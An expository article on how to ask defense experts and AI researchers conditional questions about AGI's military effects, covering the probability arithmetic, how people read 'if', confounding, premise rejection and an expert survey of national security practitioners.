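# Asking Defense Experts and AI Researchers Conditional Questions About the Military Effects of AGI

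## The two groups asked and the arithmetic of a conditional forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across most cognitive work. No country has yet had AGI in a war or an arms race, so predicting its effect on military power requires expert judgment. Researchers mainly ask two groups: defense experts (officers, officials, planners and security scholars) and AI experts (researchers, engineers and forecasters who follow the field). They might ask either group, "If AGI exists, how likely is it that one great power gains a decisive military advantage within five years?"

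Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for the policy research organization RAND, warn of an all-out race toward AGI, driven by the expectation that the first state to reach it will hold an overwhelming and lasting lead. Much of the case for racing depends on that expectation being correct.

A defense planner knows how long a military service takes to buy, test and field a new system, and what a nuclear-armed opponent can still do after losing a conventional fight, but usually lacks a settled picture of AGI, which the question asks them to assume. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with senior national security leaders conducted for OpenAI. In one, the retired Air Force lieutenant general Jack Shanahan described decision-makers torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Someone who leans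 toward the second claim will have trouble taking the premise of AGI seriously and reasoning from it.

AI researchers have the opposite problem. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. The following decade would then bring a century's worth of advances, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class nuclear submarines makes its first deployment. A machine learning researcher may have a view on whether a tenfold speed-up is possible, but a decisive advantage also depends on whether a navy could build the new sensors in quantity and put them in the right waters, who would act on the data, and how quickly the other side would change the way it hides its submarines. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told the same interviewers that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well armed forces assimilate it, and compared a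 military that cannot do so to a diner at a feast with a jaw wired shut. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, similarly argues that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to specific tasks at a reasonable cost, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable.

Even people chosen for knowing something about both subjects tend to be more familiar with one than the other. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035*, Brandt and Segal report a survey that drew 362 responses from foreign policy experts between April and June 2026. Of those who rated their own knowledge, 73 percent called themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations or global governance, while 39 percent said the same about technical developments in AI.

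### Terms and formats

Elicitation means drawing out people's judgments by a planned procedure. Statisticians use the word more narrowly. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) uses it to mean expressing what experts know about an uncertain quantity as a probability distribution. The wider sense suits AGI better because many respondents offer reasons and rankings but no probability distribution.

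The premise is the "if" part of a question, which the respondent assumes is true while answering. It doesn't have to contain the word AGI. For example, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

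A conditional judgment is what the respondent thinks would happen if the premise were true. An unconditional forecast is what the respondent expects to happen, taking into account any doubts about the premise. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also calls this an "all-things-considered" forecast. A timeline belief is the respondent's set of probabilities for when, if ever, AGI will arrive.

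Two papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, show how much a timeline belief can differ from a conditional judgment. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, forecasts that by 2027 AI will be capable of most economically valuable work done on a computer, which is close to a timeline belief. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with a massive economic and conventional military lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. This is a conditional judgment that doesn't depend on when, or whether, AGI arrives.

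Researchers collect such judgments in five main formats:

- A questionnaire gives every respondent the same items to answer alone, usually online. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) belongs to a running series of such surveys, with separate rounds on AI timelines and on security and geopolitics.
- Interviews cost more time, but the interviewer can find out what a respondent took a word to mean. Some projects mix the two: Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, collected 16 of their 111 responses by interview.
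- Workshops bring people into one room. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) convened policymakers, among them two members of Congress, with AI and national security experts to discuss warning signs of more general and autonomous AI, and steps worth taking in any case. A workshop can also produce numbers. In 2014 O'Hagan had five health experts spend a morning on training and evidence, write down private estimates of how many long-term illnesses very old people would have in 2035, and then argue their way to a joint distribution.
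- In an exercise, participants play officials in a crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months, after which a US company says it has crossed the threshold itself and asks for government support.
- For a commissioned paper, an expert writes out a full argument, as Brundage and Fearon did. The reasoning is much richer than in any survey, but there are only a handful of respondents, and nothing obliges them to state a probability.

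### The identity

The question about decisive advantage needs one repair before it fits a formula. "Within five years" counts from AGI's arrival, and in a world without AGI there is nothing to count from. Calendar dates solve this. Let A be the event that AGI exists by the end of 2035, and let M be the event that one great power gains a decisive military advantage by the end of 2040. Then:

P(M) = P(M | A) × P(A) + P(M | not A) × P(not A)

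P(M) is the unconditional forecast, the respondent's overall probability of a decisive advantage. The bar means "given", so P(M | A), the conditional judgment, is the probability of a decisive advantage given that AGI exists by 2035. P(M | not A) is the probability of the same advantage if AGI does not exist by then. P(A) is the respondent's probability that AGI exists by 2035, which is one point on their AGI timeline, and P(not A) is 1 minus P(A).

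This is the law of total probability. *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the same procedure without symbols, as thinking of different worlds, working out what would happen in each, and asking how likely each world is.

An example with invented numbers shows why the split matters. Suppose an AI researcher and a defense planner both give P(M | A) = 0.5 and P(M | not A) = 0.05. The researcher puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 0.8, and the planner puts it at 0.1.

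Researcher: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.41

Planner: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.095

The planner and the researcher agree completely about what AGI would do and disagree only about timelines. Anyone who saw only their totals would wrongly conclude that the planner considers AGI militarily unimportant. Briefing the planner on AGI-enabled weapons would be pointless, since the planner already shares the researcher's view of them.

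Suppose an intelligence analyst and a retired admiral both give P(M | not A) = 0.1 and arrive at a total P(M) of 0.30. The analyst has P(A) = 0.5 and P(M | A) = 0.5, while the admiral has P(A) = 0.25 and P(M | A) = 0.9.

Analyst: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30

Admiral: 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30

In a meeting, the analyst and the admiral would think they agreed, because their overall forecasts of a decisive advantage are similar. But the analyst thinks AGI is twice as likely as the admiral does, while the admiral thinks AGI would be much more likely to produce a decisive advantage. These differences offset each other only until both accept that AGI has arrived. P(A) would then be 1 for each of them, and their forecasts would jump to 0.5 for the analyst and 0.9 for the admiral.

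| Expert | P(A) | P(M given A) | P(M given not A) | P(M) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researcher | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Defense planner | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Intelligence analyst | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Retired admiral | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

Karger and colleagues found something like the second case when they surveyed economists and other groups. They asked for unconditional forecasts of the US economy, then for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and for the probability of each scenario. The identity then has three terms, one for each scenario. The economists' unconditional forecasts were fairly close together, but the range of outcomes they thought plausible was considerably wider under the rapid scenario. An official who read only the unconditional forecasts would have missed most of the uncertainty about what highly capable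 AI would do.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends building forecasts around conditional questions because decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about empirical facts, theoretical models or values. Estimates of P(M) alone do not show the source of the disagreement.

P(M | not A) is the easiest term to forget. A respondent who gives 0.5 with AGI and 0.45 without it thinks a decisive advantage is about equally likely either way. One who gives 0.5 and 0.05 thinks it is much more likely with AGI. Researchers who ask only about the world with AGI will record the same answer from both. The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this with "conditional pairs", in which people forecast an outcome twice, once supposing that an earlier event happens and once supposing that it does not. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees*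 (2024) applies this format to the risk of human extinction from AI. Even then, the difference between the two answers only roughly indicates AGI's own effect, because a world that reaches AGI by 2035 probably differs in other ways too, such as how much the great powers spent on developing it.

The identity holds for each person's answers, but it can fail for a group's average answers. Averaging the analyst's and the admiral's answers gives P(A) = 0.375, P(M | A) = 0.7 and P(M | not A) = 0.1, which combine to 0.325, although both experts put P(M) at 0.30. The figures differ because the person with the higher conditional judgment has the lower P(A). Researchers therefore need to keep each respondent's answers together and do the multiplication before averaging.

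### What a good design has to achieve

All of this assumes that the number a respondent gives for P(M | A) really is P(M | A). Respondents must therefore accept the premise for the sake of the question and all understand it the same way. The researcher must also record the premise's likelihood separately.

A respondent can accept a premise without believing it. The planner in the example gives AGI a 10 percent chance and could still answer 0.5 in good faith. But a planner who cannot set the doubt aside may write 0.1, and readers will mistake that for a view about AGI's military value. CNAS handles the problem by positing a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether or when it will emerge. The RAND exercise left open whether AGI existed. Its players heard a company claim to have reached AGI, and they discussed having to judge whether such technical claims were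 true. That is realistic and good practice for officials, but the players' recommendations mix their doubts about the claim with their views on what AGI would bring.

It is hard to ensure that respondents share an understanding of AGI. Predd and colleagues found that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought there was to act, which depended on how each of them defined AGI. The editors of the RAND and Pennsylvania collection did not ask contributors to use a particular definition, so the apparent disagreement between Fearon and Brundage about AGI may partly reflect different definitions. The outcome also needs a careful definition. Mitre describes two routes by which AGI could upset the military balance: a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a capability for a disarming first strike in cyberspace, and a slower shift in the terms of competition as militaries adopt AGI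 at scale. Either could count as a "decisive advantage", yet a planner might reasonably consider the first very unlikely by 2040 and the second an even bet.

The survey Brandt and Segal describe shows how this kind of ambiguity makes results hard to interpret. Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to predict how widely the ability to build frontier AI would spread by 2035. Their answers clustered toward both ends, with only 10 percent between 40 and 60. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree about whether scaling laws (the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power) will hold, or may have different ideas of what counts as diffusion. Readers can't tell which from the slider positions alone. O'Hagan recommends writing down the definition and having every expert agree to it before anyone gives a number.

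Recording P(A) separately takes the least effort of the three, since it adds only one question. It also lets the researcher check the other answers, because any three of the four quantities normally determine the fourth. A planner who gives 0.5 with AGI, 0.05 without it and 0.41 overall has implied an 80 percent chance of AGI by 2035. If the same planner then puts that chance at 10 percent, at least one of the answers doesn't mean what the researcher intended, and an interviewer can ask which. With all four answers from both groups, the researcher can also work out how much of the gap between defense experts and AI researchers comes from their timelines and how much from their views of what AGI would do.

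## How people understand and answer an "if" question

A respondent's four answers may be inconsistent because people read the word "if" in more than one way. Two experts with the same beliefs about AGI can give answers as different as 3 percent and 60 percent to the same question.

### The Ramsey test

In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote that when two people argue about whether q will happen if p does, and neither is sure of p, they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. Philosophers now call this the Ramsey test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001). Skovgaard-Olsen, Stephan and Waldmann, in *Conditionals and the Hierarchy of Causal Queries*, quote a version that psychologists use, in which a person adds the premise to their beliefs, changes their other beliefs only as much as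 consistency requires, and then judges the outcome.

Suppose a defense planner hears the question from the previous section: if AGI exists by the end of 2035, will one great power gain a decisive military advantage by the end of 2040? The planner first adds AGI to their picture of 2035, then changes the beliefs that conflict with it. A planner who expected AI progress to stall around 2030 has to drop that expectation, and should probably assume more data centers and more spending on chips. Most beliefs can stay, such as that submarines take years to build and that China has nuclear weapons. The planner then judges how likely a decisive advantage is in this adjusted world.

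The planner's doubt about AGI does not affect the last step. In symbols, P(M | A) = P(A and M) / P(A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the division with a rectangle that represents all the possibilities. The part where A is false is cut off, and P(M | A) is the proportion of the remaining piece where M is true, however small that piece is.

This describes what a good answer involves, but psychologists still disagree about how people mentally work one out. One possibility is that they use a causal model, a mental picture of what causes what.

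### One belief, three answers

Suppose the planner puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 5 percent, and the chance of a decisive advantage given AGI at 60 percent. Someone then asks, "How likely is it that if AGI exists by 2035, one power gains a decisive advantage by 2040?" Depending on the reading of "if", the planner could answer:

Conditional probability: P(M | A) = 0.60

Conjunction ("A and M"): 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03

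Material conditional ("not A, or M"): 1 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.98

Only the first is a conditional judgment. The conjunction is the chance that AGI arrives and a decisive advantage follows. The material conditional comes from logic textbooks, where "if A then M" is false only when A is true and M is false. The planner gives that case a probability of 2 percent.

An analyst who mistakes the 3 percent for the conditional judgment will report that this planner sees almost no chance of a decisive advantage even with AGI, when the planner thinks it more likely than not. If the analyst then uses the 3 percent as P(M | A) in the identity, the analyst counts the planner's doubt about AGI twice. The branch with AGI comes to 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015, a twentieth of the planner's real figure.

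The problem gets worse when we compare groups. An AI researcher who also gives P(M | A) = 0.6, but puts the chance of AGI at 80 percent, would answer 48 percent if they took the question to be asking for the chance of both A and M. A difference in timelines would again look like a disagreement about AGI's military effects.

If an analyst knows P(A) and knows that the planner gave a joint probability, the analyst can recover the conditional judgment by division (0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6). Otherwise, the analyst can't distinguish the planner's answer from that of someone who thinks AGI would hardly matter.

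A quick way to check which reading someone used is to ask the opposite question too: if AGI exists by 2035, how likely is it that no power gains a decisive advantage? On the conditional reading, the planner's two answers are 60 and 40 percent, which add up to 100. On the conjunction reading they are 3 and 2 percent, which add up to 5, and on the material reading they are 98 and 97 percent, which add up to 195. The check does not work for anyone who gets the second answer by subtracting the first from 100.

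Analysts can mostly ignore the material reading, because it makes every "if" statement with an unlikely premise probable, including pairs that contradict each other, like the 98 and 97 percent above. *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model* gives the example of a fair coin: "If we spin the coin 100 times then we will get 100 heads." On the material reading, this statement becomes more believable as the coin becomes less likely to be spun.

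### Which reading people use

Psychologists have tested this by giving people exact frequencies, so that each reading of the statement gives a different probability. *Conditionals and conditional probability* (Evans, Handley and Over, 2003) reports three such experiments. Half the participants judged the statement by the conditional probability, and most of the others used the conjunction. The results ruled out the material conditional.

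Oberauer and Wilhelm (2003), in *The Meaning(s) of “If”*, described a pack of 2,000 cards, each with a red or blue A or B, and asked how likely the statement "If a card has an A, then it is red" was to be true of a random draw of ten cards. One version of the pack had 90 red As, 10 blue As and 1,900 Bs. The premise therefore had a probability of 5 percent, as in the planner's example, while the conditional probability was 90 percent and the probability of the conjunction was 4.5 percent. In an internet survey of 2,255 people, each of whom saw one version, 52 percent gave the statement exactly the same probability as they gave to an A card being red. Ten percent gave it the same probability as they gave to drawing a red A, and many people's answers matched neither estimate.

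*Understanding Conditionals in the East* (Nakamura, Shao and colleagues, 2018) repeated a French experiment, using 372 Chinese and Japanese students. The students saw seven chips. Four were square, and three of those four were black. For "If the chip is square, then it is black", the conditional probability is 3/4, the probability of the conjunction is 3/7 and the probability of the material conditional is 6/7.

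| Experiment | Conditional probability (%) | Conjunction (%) | Material conditional (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oberauer and Wilhelm, internet survey | 52 | 10 | hardly any |
| French participants, reported by Nakamura and colleagues | 69 | 14 | 2 |
| Chinese students, same source | 51 | 7 | 0 |
| Japanese students, same source | 62 | 8 | 3 |

Another 15 percent of the Chinese students and 16 percent of the Japanese students also gave 3/7, but seem to have reached it differently, by multiplying the share of chips that are square, 4/7, by the share of square chips that are black, 3/4. None of the French participants did this. When the statement took the form of a bet, the figures rose to 25 and 30 percent. These students had apparently found the conditional probability and then lowered it to account for the chance that the premise was false. A defense expert who doubts that AGI will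 arrive could easily do the same.

Missing information seems to make the conditional reading harder to apply. Pfeifer and Tulkki (2017), in *Abductive, Causal, and Counterfactual Conditionals Under Incomplete Probabilistic Knowledge*, gave 80 Finnish students 18 problems each, most of which hid some sides of a die or some patient records. The students answered with a lower and an upper bound. Of the 1,440 responses, 32.1 percent fitted the conditional probability exactly, 29.9 percent fitted the conjunction and 0.2 percent fitted the material conditional. The 32.1 percent somewhat understates the conditional reading, because other students considered only the right cases but forgot the hidden ones in one or both bounds. Still, the conjunction reading was far more common here than in the card survey, and people forecasting the effects of AGI also lack most of the relevant information.

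Practice changes how people interpret "if" statements. *The empirical study of norms is just what we are missing* reports that nearly half of adults interpret them as conjunctions, and that many who start that way switch to the conditional probability without any feedback. Over a run of 71 die problems, the share of people who answered with the conditional probability rose from around 40 percent to nearly 80 percent. The conjunction is probably easier to calculate, since a person only has to count the black squares and divide by all the chips. To get the conditional probability, they must first set the round chips aside. People who answer a survey with a single "if" question have had no practice, so a couple of warm-up problems with cards or dice would be worth the two minutes.

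It isn't clear how far these findings apply to questions about AGI. Nakamura and colleagues say that conjunction answers do not appear when people judge everyday statements, such as "If global warming continues, then Hamburg will be flooded". *The probability of causal conditionals*, by Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, reports three experiments on statements about causes that also supported the conditional probability reading. A question about AGI and military power looks more like the Hamburg statement than like one about a pack of cards. But none of these experiments tested defense experts or used a premise that respondents found far-fetched or badly defined. Some experts reject such a premise outright, which is a different problem from misreading "if".

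Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues found another complication that does affect everyday statements. They asked people to suppose a premise and judge the outcome, and also to rate the whole "if" sentence. The two answers agreed well when the premise made the outcome more likely, as in "If Paul pushes down the gas pedal, then the car will speed up", but differed when the premise was irrelevant. People gave low ratings to sentences like "If Paul is wearing a shirt, then his car will function normally", even though the car would very probably function normally.

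A planner may be sure that the United States will be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, with or without AGI. That planner may still give a low probability to the sentence "If AGI exists by 2035, the United States will still be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack," because AGI seems to have nothing to do with retaliation. A researcher would then record a doubt about the nuclear deterrent that the planner doesn't have. It is safer to ask "Suppose AGI exists by 2035. How likely is it that the United States can still retaliate?" than to ask for the probability of an "if" sentence.

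### Why a vivid cause raises the estimate

The conjunction reading produces numbers that are too low, but a well-chosen story can raise estimates. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in the same year.

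Every future with both an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Yet the forecasters gave a geometric mean of 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion with the suspension. The longer story came out more than three times as likely. (A geometric mean multiplies the n answers and takes the nth root, which stops a few large answers from dominating.)

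Tversky and Kahneman argue that people find it more natural to judge how strongly a cause leads to an effect than to judge how likely the two are together. A suspension of relations would be quite plausible if the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and that fairly high conditional estimate raises the estimate for the pair. A forecaster who reads only about the suspension has to think of a reason for it, and may not think of Poland. A second pair of questions fits this account. The forecasters put the probability of a 30 percent fall in US oil consumption at 0.22 percent, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36 percent. Tversky and Kahneman suggest this gap is smaller because a big fall in consumption makes people think of prices anyway.

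Something similar could happen with AGI. A researcher could ask one group how likely it is that a great power becomes able to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces by 2040, and ask another how likely it is that AGI arrives, finds a way to track submarines, and so gives a great power that ability by 2040. The second group may well give the higher number. Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none could notice the conflict, and respondents to most AGI surveys would be in the same position.

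Asking about each part separately helps. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65 percent of students estimated that the percentage of men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack was higher than the percentage who had had a heart attack. When students first estimated the percentage of men over 55, only 31 percent made this mistake. A survey about AGI can do the same by asking for P(A) before asking about anything that includes A.

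P(M | A and submarine tracking) can reasonably be much higher than P(M | A), so adding detail to a premise is not a mistake in itself. But the more detailed premise is also less likely to come true, and a researcher who wants the overall forecast has to multiply the conditional probability by that lower probability.

### Learning that AGI exists, and making it exist

Even when everyone reads "if" as a conditional probability, the question can be about either observing the condition or bringing it about. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on betting markets, explains that a high probability of A given B is a reason to expect A if you observe B, but doesn't show what happens if you do B. In the standard example, a falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down will not cause one.

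AGI by 2030 would be a bit like the barometer. Someone who learned of it would also learn something about how it came about, most likely through very heavy investment and perhaps through an intense race between the United States and China. A race could raise the risk of war by itself. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which AGI has no effect on war at all:

- The chance of an intense race is 50 percent.
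- AGI arrives by 2030 with probability 0.3 if there is a race and 0.1 if there isn't.
- War between the two countries breaks out by 2035 with probability 0.2 if there is a race and 0.04 if there isn't, whether or not AGI arrives.

The chance of AGI is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. Three quarters of that comes from worlds with a race, since 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75. So:

P(war | learning that AGI exists) = 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.16

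The same steps give 0.11 for learning that AGI does not exist. Now suppose instead that AGI comes from a lucky discovery that has nothing to do with the race. The chance of a race stays at 50 percent:

P(war | making AGI exist) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12

That is also the risk of war if nobody makes the discovery. An intelligence officer who wants early warning of war needs the 16 percent, because the arrival of AGI is a sign that war is more likely. For deciding whether to delay AGI, an official needs the 12 percent. If that official compared 16 with 11 instead, delay would seem to cut the risk of war by five percentage points, though in this example it would not change the risk.

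Economists and epidemiologists call this problem confounding, and it affects forecasts too. The blogger dynomight argues in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional prediction markets have all the same problems as observational studies. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which a market puts the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States at one in three if Hillary Clinton wins the presidency, although electing her does nothing to cause an attack. Kim Jong-un's hold on power in North Korea affects both the election result and the risk of an attack.

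The choice between "if AGI arrives" and "if AGI were to arrive" may not tell respondents whether to imagine learning that AGI has arrived or making it arrive. Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues tested a similar contrast with animations in which a falling bowling ball set off a hidden machine that released a yellow ball and then a red one. The yellow ball didn't cause the red one to drop. On average, participants rated the plain "if" sentence linking the two balls 0.11 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the matching sentence about what would not have happened otherwise. But in a follow-up with 166 people that put all the plain sentences in the past tense, the gap disappeared for sentences that named the earlier event first, as a question about AGI followed by war does. Pfeifer and Tulkki also found no significant difference between "is" and "were" wordings.

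It is better for a question to spell out how AGI comes about. A question about learning that AGI exists could say: "It is January 2031 and you learn that AGI exists. You have heard no other news. How likely is war between the United States and China by 2035?" A question about making AGI could say: "Picture 2029 as you expect it to be, including AI investment and relations between the United States and China. An unforeseen discovery then produces AGI within a year. How likely is war by 2035?" The second question has to be paired with one in which 2029 is the same but nobody makes the discovery. The identity in the previous section uses answers to the first question, while policy advice needs answers to the second, so a survey meant to provide both an overall forecast and policy advice has to ask both.

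### Unlikely premises

Under the Ramsey test, people change their other beliefs as little as possible, but there may be several ways to do that. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you can be confident that a match will light if you strike it, and equally confident that it won't if you dip it in water and strike it. Nobody needs to mention that an ordinary match is dry, but a skeptic asked about AGI in 2030 has no ordinary case to assume.

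Suppose a planner gives AGI by 2030 a 2 percent chance, with 1 percent for each of two routes. If AGI comes from a secret government program, the probability of a decisive advantage is 0.8. If it comes from a cheap method that anyone can copy, the probability is 0.1. The planner's probability of a decisive advantage, given AGI by 2030, is therefore (0.008 + 0.001) / 0.02 = 0.45. Moving half a percentage point from the second route to the first raises it to (0.012 + 0.0005) / 0.02 = 0.625, an increase of more than 17 points. If AGI had a 50 percent chance, split evenly between the same two routes, the same shift would raise the answer by only 0.7 points.

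A skeptic's conditional judgment depends heavily on small differences between possibilities the skeptic has rarely thought about. Two skeptics may give very different numbers because one pictured a secret program and the other a published method, and the same person might answer differently a week later. Specifying a few details in the premise reduces this problem. A respondent who gives AGI by 2030 a probability of exactly zero has no conditional probability to report, because the formula would divide by zero.

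Researchers also can't easily find out who was right. They normally score forecasts by comparing the probabilities with what happened. The commonly used Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A planner who gives a 60 percent chance of a decisive advantage if AGI arrives would score 0.16 if AGI arrives and the advantage follows, and 0.36 if AGI arrives and it doesn't. If AGI does not arrive, there is no outcome to compare with the 60 percent.

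Most people see it this way too. When Nakamura and colleagues let participants answer "neither true nor false", between 52 and 63 percent in each country gave that answer for "If the chip is square, then it is black" when the chip was round. Between 75 and 80 percent said that a bet on the sentence was called off. Conditional prediction markets also cancel bets when the premise fails. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* describes a contract that costs $0.12, pays $1 if the outcome occurs, and refunds the $0.12 if the premise fails.

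If each premise has a 5 percent chance of coming true, a researcher would need about twenty separate questions to expect one that could be scored. In the planner's case, that question couldn't be scored until 2040, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 60 percent was a better answer than 30. The causal version is even harder to score because nobody can observe the same 2029 both with and without the discovery.

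It would be a mistake to solve this problem by scoring the forecast as if the predicted effect had not happened whenever AGI fails to arrive. A planner who misread the question and answered 3 percent would then get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0009, while one who read it correctly and answered 60 percent would get 0.36. Respondents who knew about the rule would have good reason to give the probability that AGI arrives and the effect follows, instead of the conditional probability. Without such a rule, though, an expert who considers AGI very unlikely can give almost any conditional judgment with little risk of being proved wrong.

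## How defense respondents reject a premise and what that does to the results

An expert who thinks AGI is very unlikely may never give a conditional judgment. Premise rejection includes both leaving the question blank and giving a number in answer to a different question.

An expert can accept the premise and still think that AGI is unlikely or would change little. A planner who gives AGI a 5 percent chance by 2035, and argues that even with AGI no navy could find every enemy submarine at once, has answered both how likely AGI is and what it would do. Doubt about whether AGI will arrive becomes a problem when it stops respondents from giving a conditional judgment or changes their estimate of its effects.

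### Forms of rejection and how to detect them

Open refusal is the easiest to see. A respondent skips the question, abandons the survey, or writes in a comment box that AGI isn't worth discussing. Researchers can spot this if they count the answers to each question separately, but people also skip questions because they are tired or busy. In Brandt and Segal's survey of foreign policy experts, 119 of the 362 responses covered only the first two sections. AGI is unlikely to be the reason, because the survey asked about "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced systems at any given time. Researchers can learn more by comparing how many people skip an AGI question with how many skip a neighboring question of similar difficulty.

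A respondent who answers "unsure" may accept the premise but find the outcome hard to predict, may not know what AGI means, or may object to the question but not want to say so. A follow-up question listing these reasons is the quickest way to find out which applies. Researchers can also ask the same people about a more familiar technology. Someone who is unsure about AGI but has firm views on how hypersonic missiles would affect a war in 2040 probably has a reason beyond general caution about forecasting.

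"Never" is a valid answer to the question of when AGI will arrive. But respondents reject the premise of a conditional question if they answer that AGI can't give anyone a decisive advantage because it will never exist. Researchers can follow up by asking how likely AGI is. Many respondents who say "never" probably mean a 1 or 2 percent chance, not zero, in which case the conditional question still has an answer.

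Redefinition is easy to miss because the resulting number looks ordinary. The respondent keeps the word AGI but pictures a better version of today's tools, perhaps a chatbot that drafts orders faster, and might then give a 5 percent chance of a decisive advantage, which is sensible for a better chatbot. Researchers can catch this by asking respondents to describe in a sentence or two what the system they imagined could do. Respondents' reasons also help. If a colonel explains a low answer by saying that language models make things up and an analyst has to check everything, the colonel is probably thinking of current systems, because an AI at human level across most cognitive work could do the checking about as well as the analyst.

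In silent discounting, a respondent lowers a conditional answer because the premise seems unlikely, but doesn't say so. The resulting number can be the same as if they had misread "if A then M" as "A and M". But a planner may understand the question and still feel that writing 60 percent would endorse the hype about AGI. One way to detect discounting is to ask about an outcome that AGI would make almost certain. A survey could ask, "If AGI exists by 2035, how likely is it that at least one country's armed forces use it for some purpose by 2040?" Anyone who accepts the premise should answer close to 100 percent, so a planner who answers 10 percent is probably reporting the chance of AGI instead.

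Respondents who think AGI unlikely may give low conditional judgments even if they accept the premise, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that they rejected it. For example, an expert who believes that machines cope badly with messy data may think AGI is both hard to build and hard to use in war.

Players in an exercise can contest the scenario by arguing that the event couldn't happen, demanding more evidence, or carrying on as if it were a bluff. Real officials would also question a company's claim to have reached AGI, as the players in the RAND exercise did, so an organizer shouldn't count every doubt as rejection. A note-taker can list remarks about whether the claim is true separately from remarks about what to do if it is. Afterward, each player can privately write down how likely they thought the claim was to be true. If a player who wrote 20 percent recommended waiting,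 the organizer will know not to treat that recommendation as a view about AGI.

People who are confident about AGI can reject premises too. One respondent surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues called a breakthrough toward AGI "inevitable". A researcher also needs to know how probable a decisive advantage would be if there were no AGI by 2035. Someone with that respondent's view may refuse to imagine such a world, or may imagine one with systems that are equivalent to AGI but not called AGI.

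### The IST survey

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed national security practitioners about AGI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed responses between April 30 and July 15, 2026. They recruited a convenience sample through their professional networks and by asking participants to suggest others. Most respondents answered online, which took 30 to 50 minutes, while 16 answered in an interview. IST offered each of them $150. Of the 111, 87 percent had worked for the US government and 93 percent had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy.

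IST defined AGI-like systems as future AI with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains", and artificial superintelligence (ASI)-like systems as AI with "knowledge and intelligence significantly surpassing humans in all domains". For each, respondents gave the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for its arrival year. Someone who answers 2028, 2032 and 2050 for AGI gives it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2028, even odds by 2032 and a 90 percent chance by 2050. IST treated the middle year as the respondent's best guess.

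The 90th-percentile result below comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey. The other results come from the report itself.

| Result | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Median best guess for AGI-like systems | 2032 |
| Best guess of 2032 or earlier | 63% |
| Best guess of 2035 or earlier | 80% |
| Median 90th-percentile date for AGI-like systems | 2040 |
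| Median best guess for the step from AGI to ASI | 2038 |
| Said the step from AGI to ASI would never happen | 20 people |
| Gave inconsistent percentiles | 17 people |
| Unsure how AI will reshape conflict | 32% |

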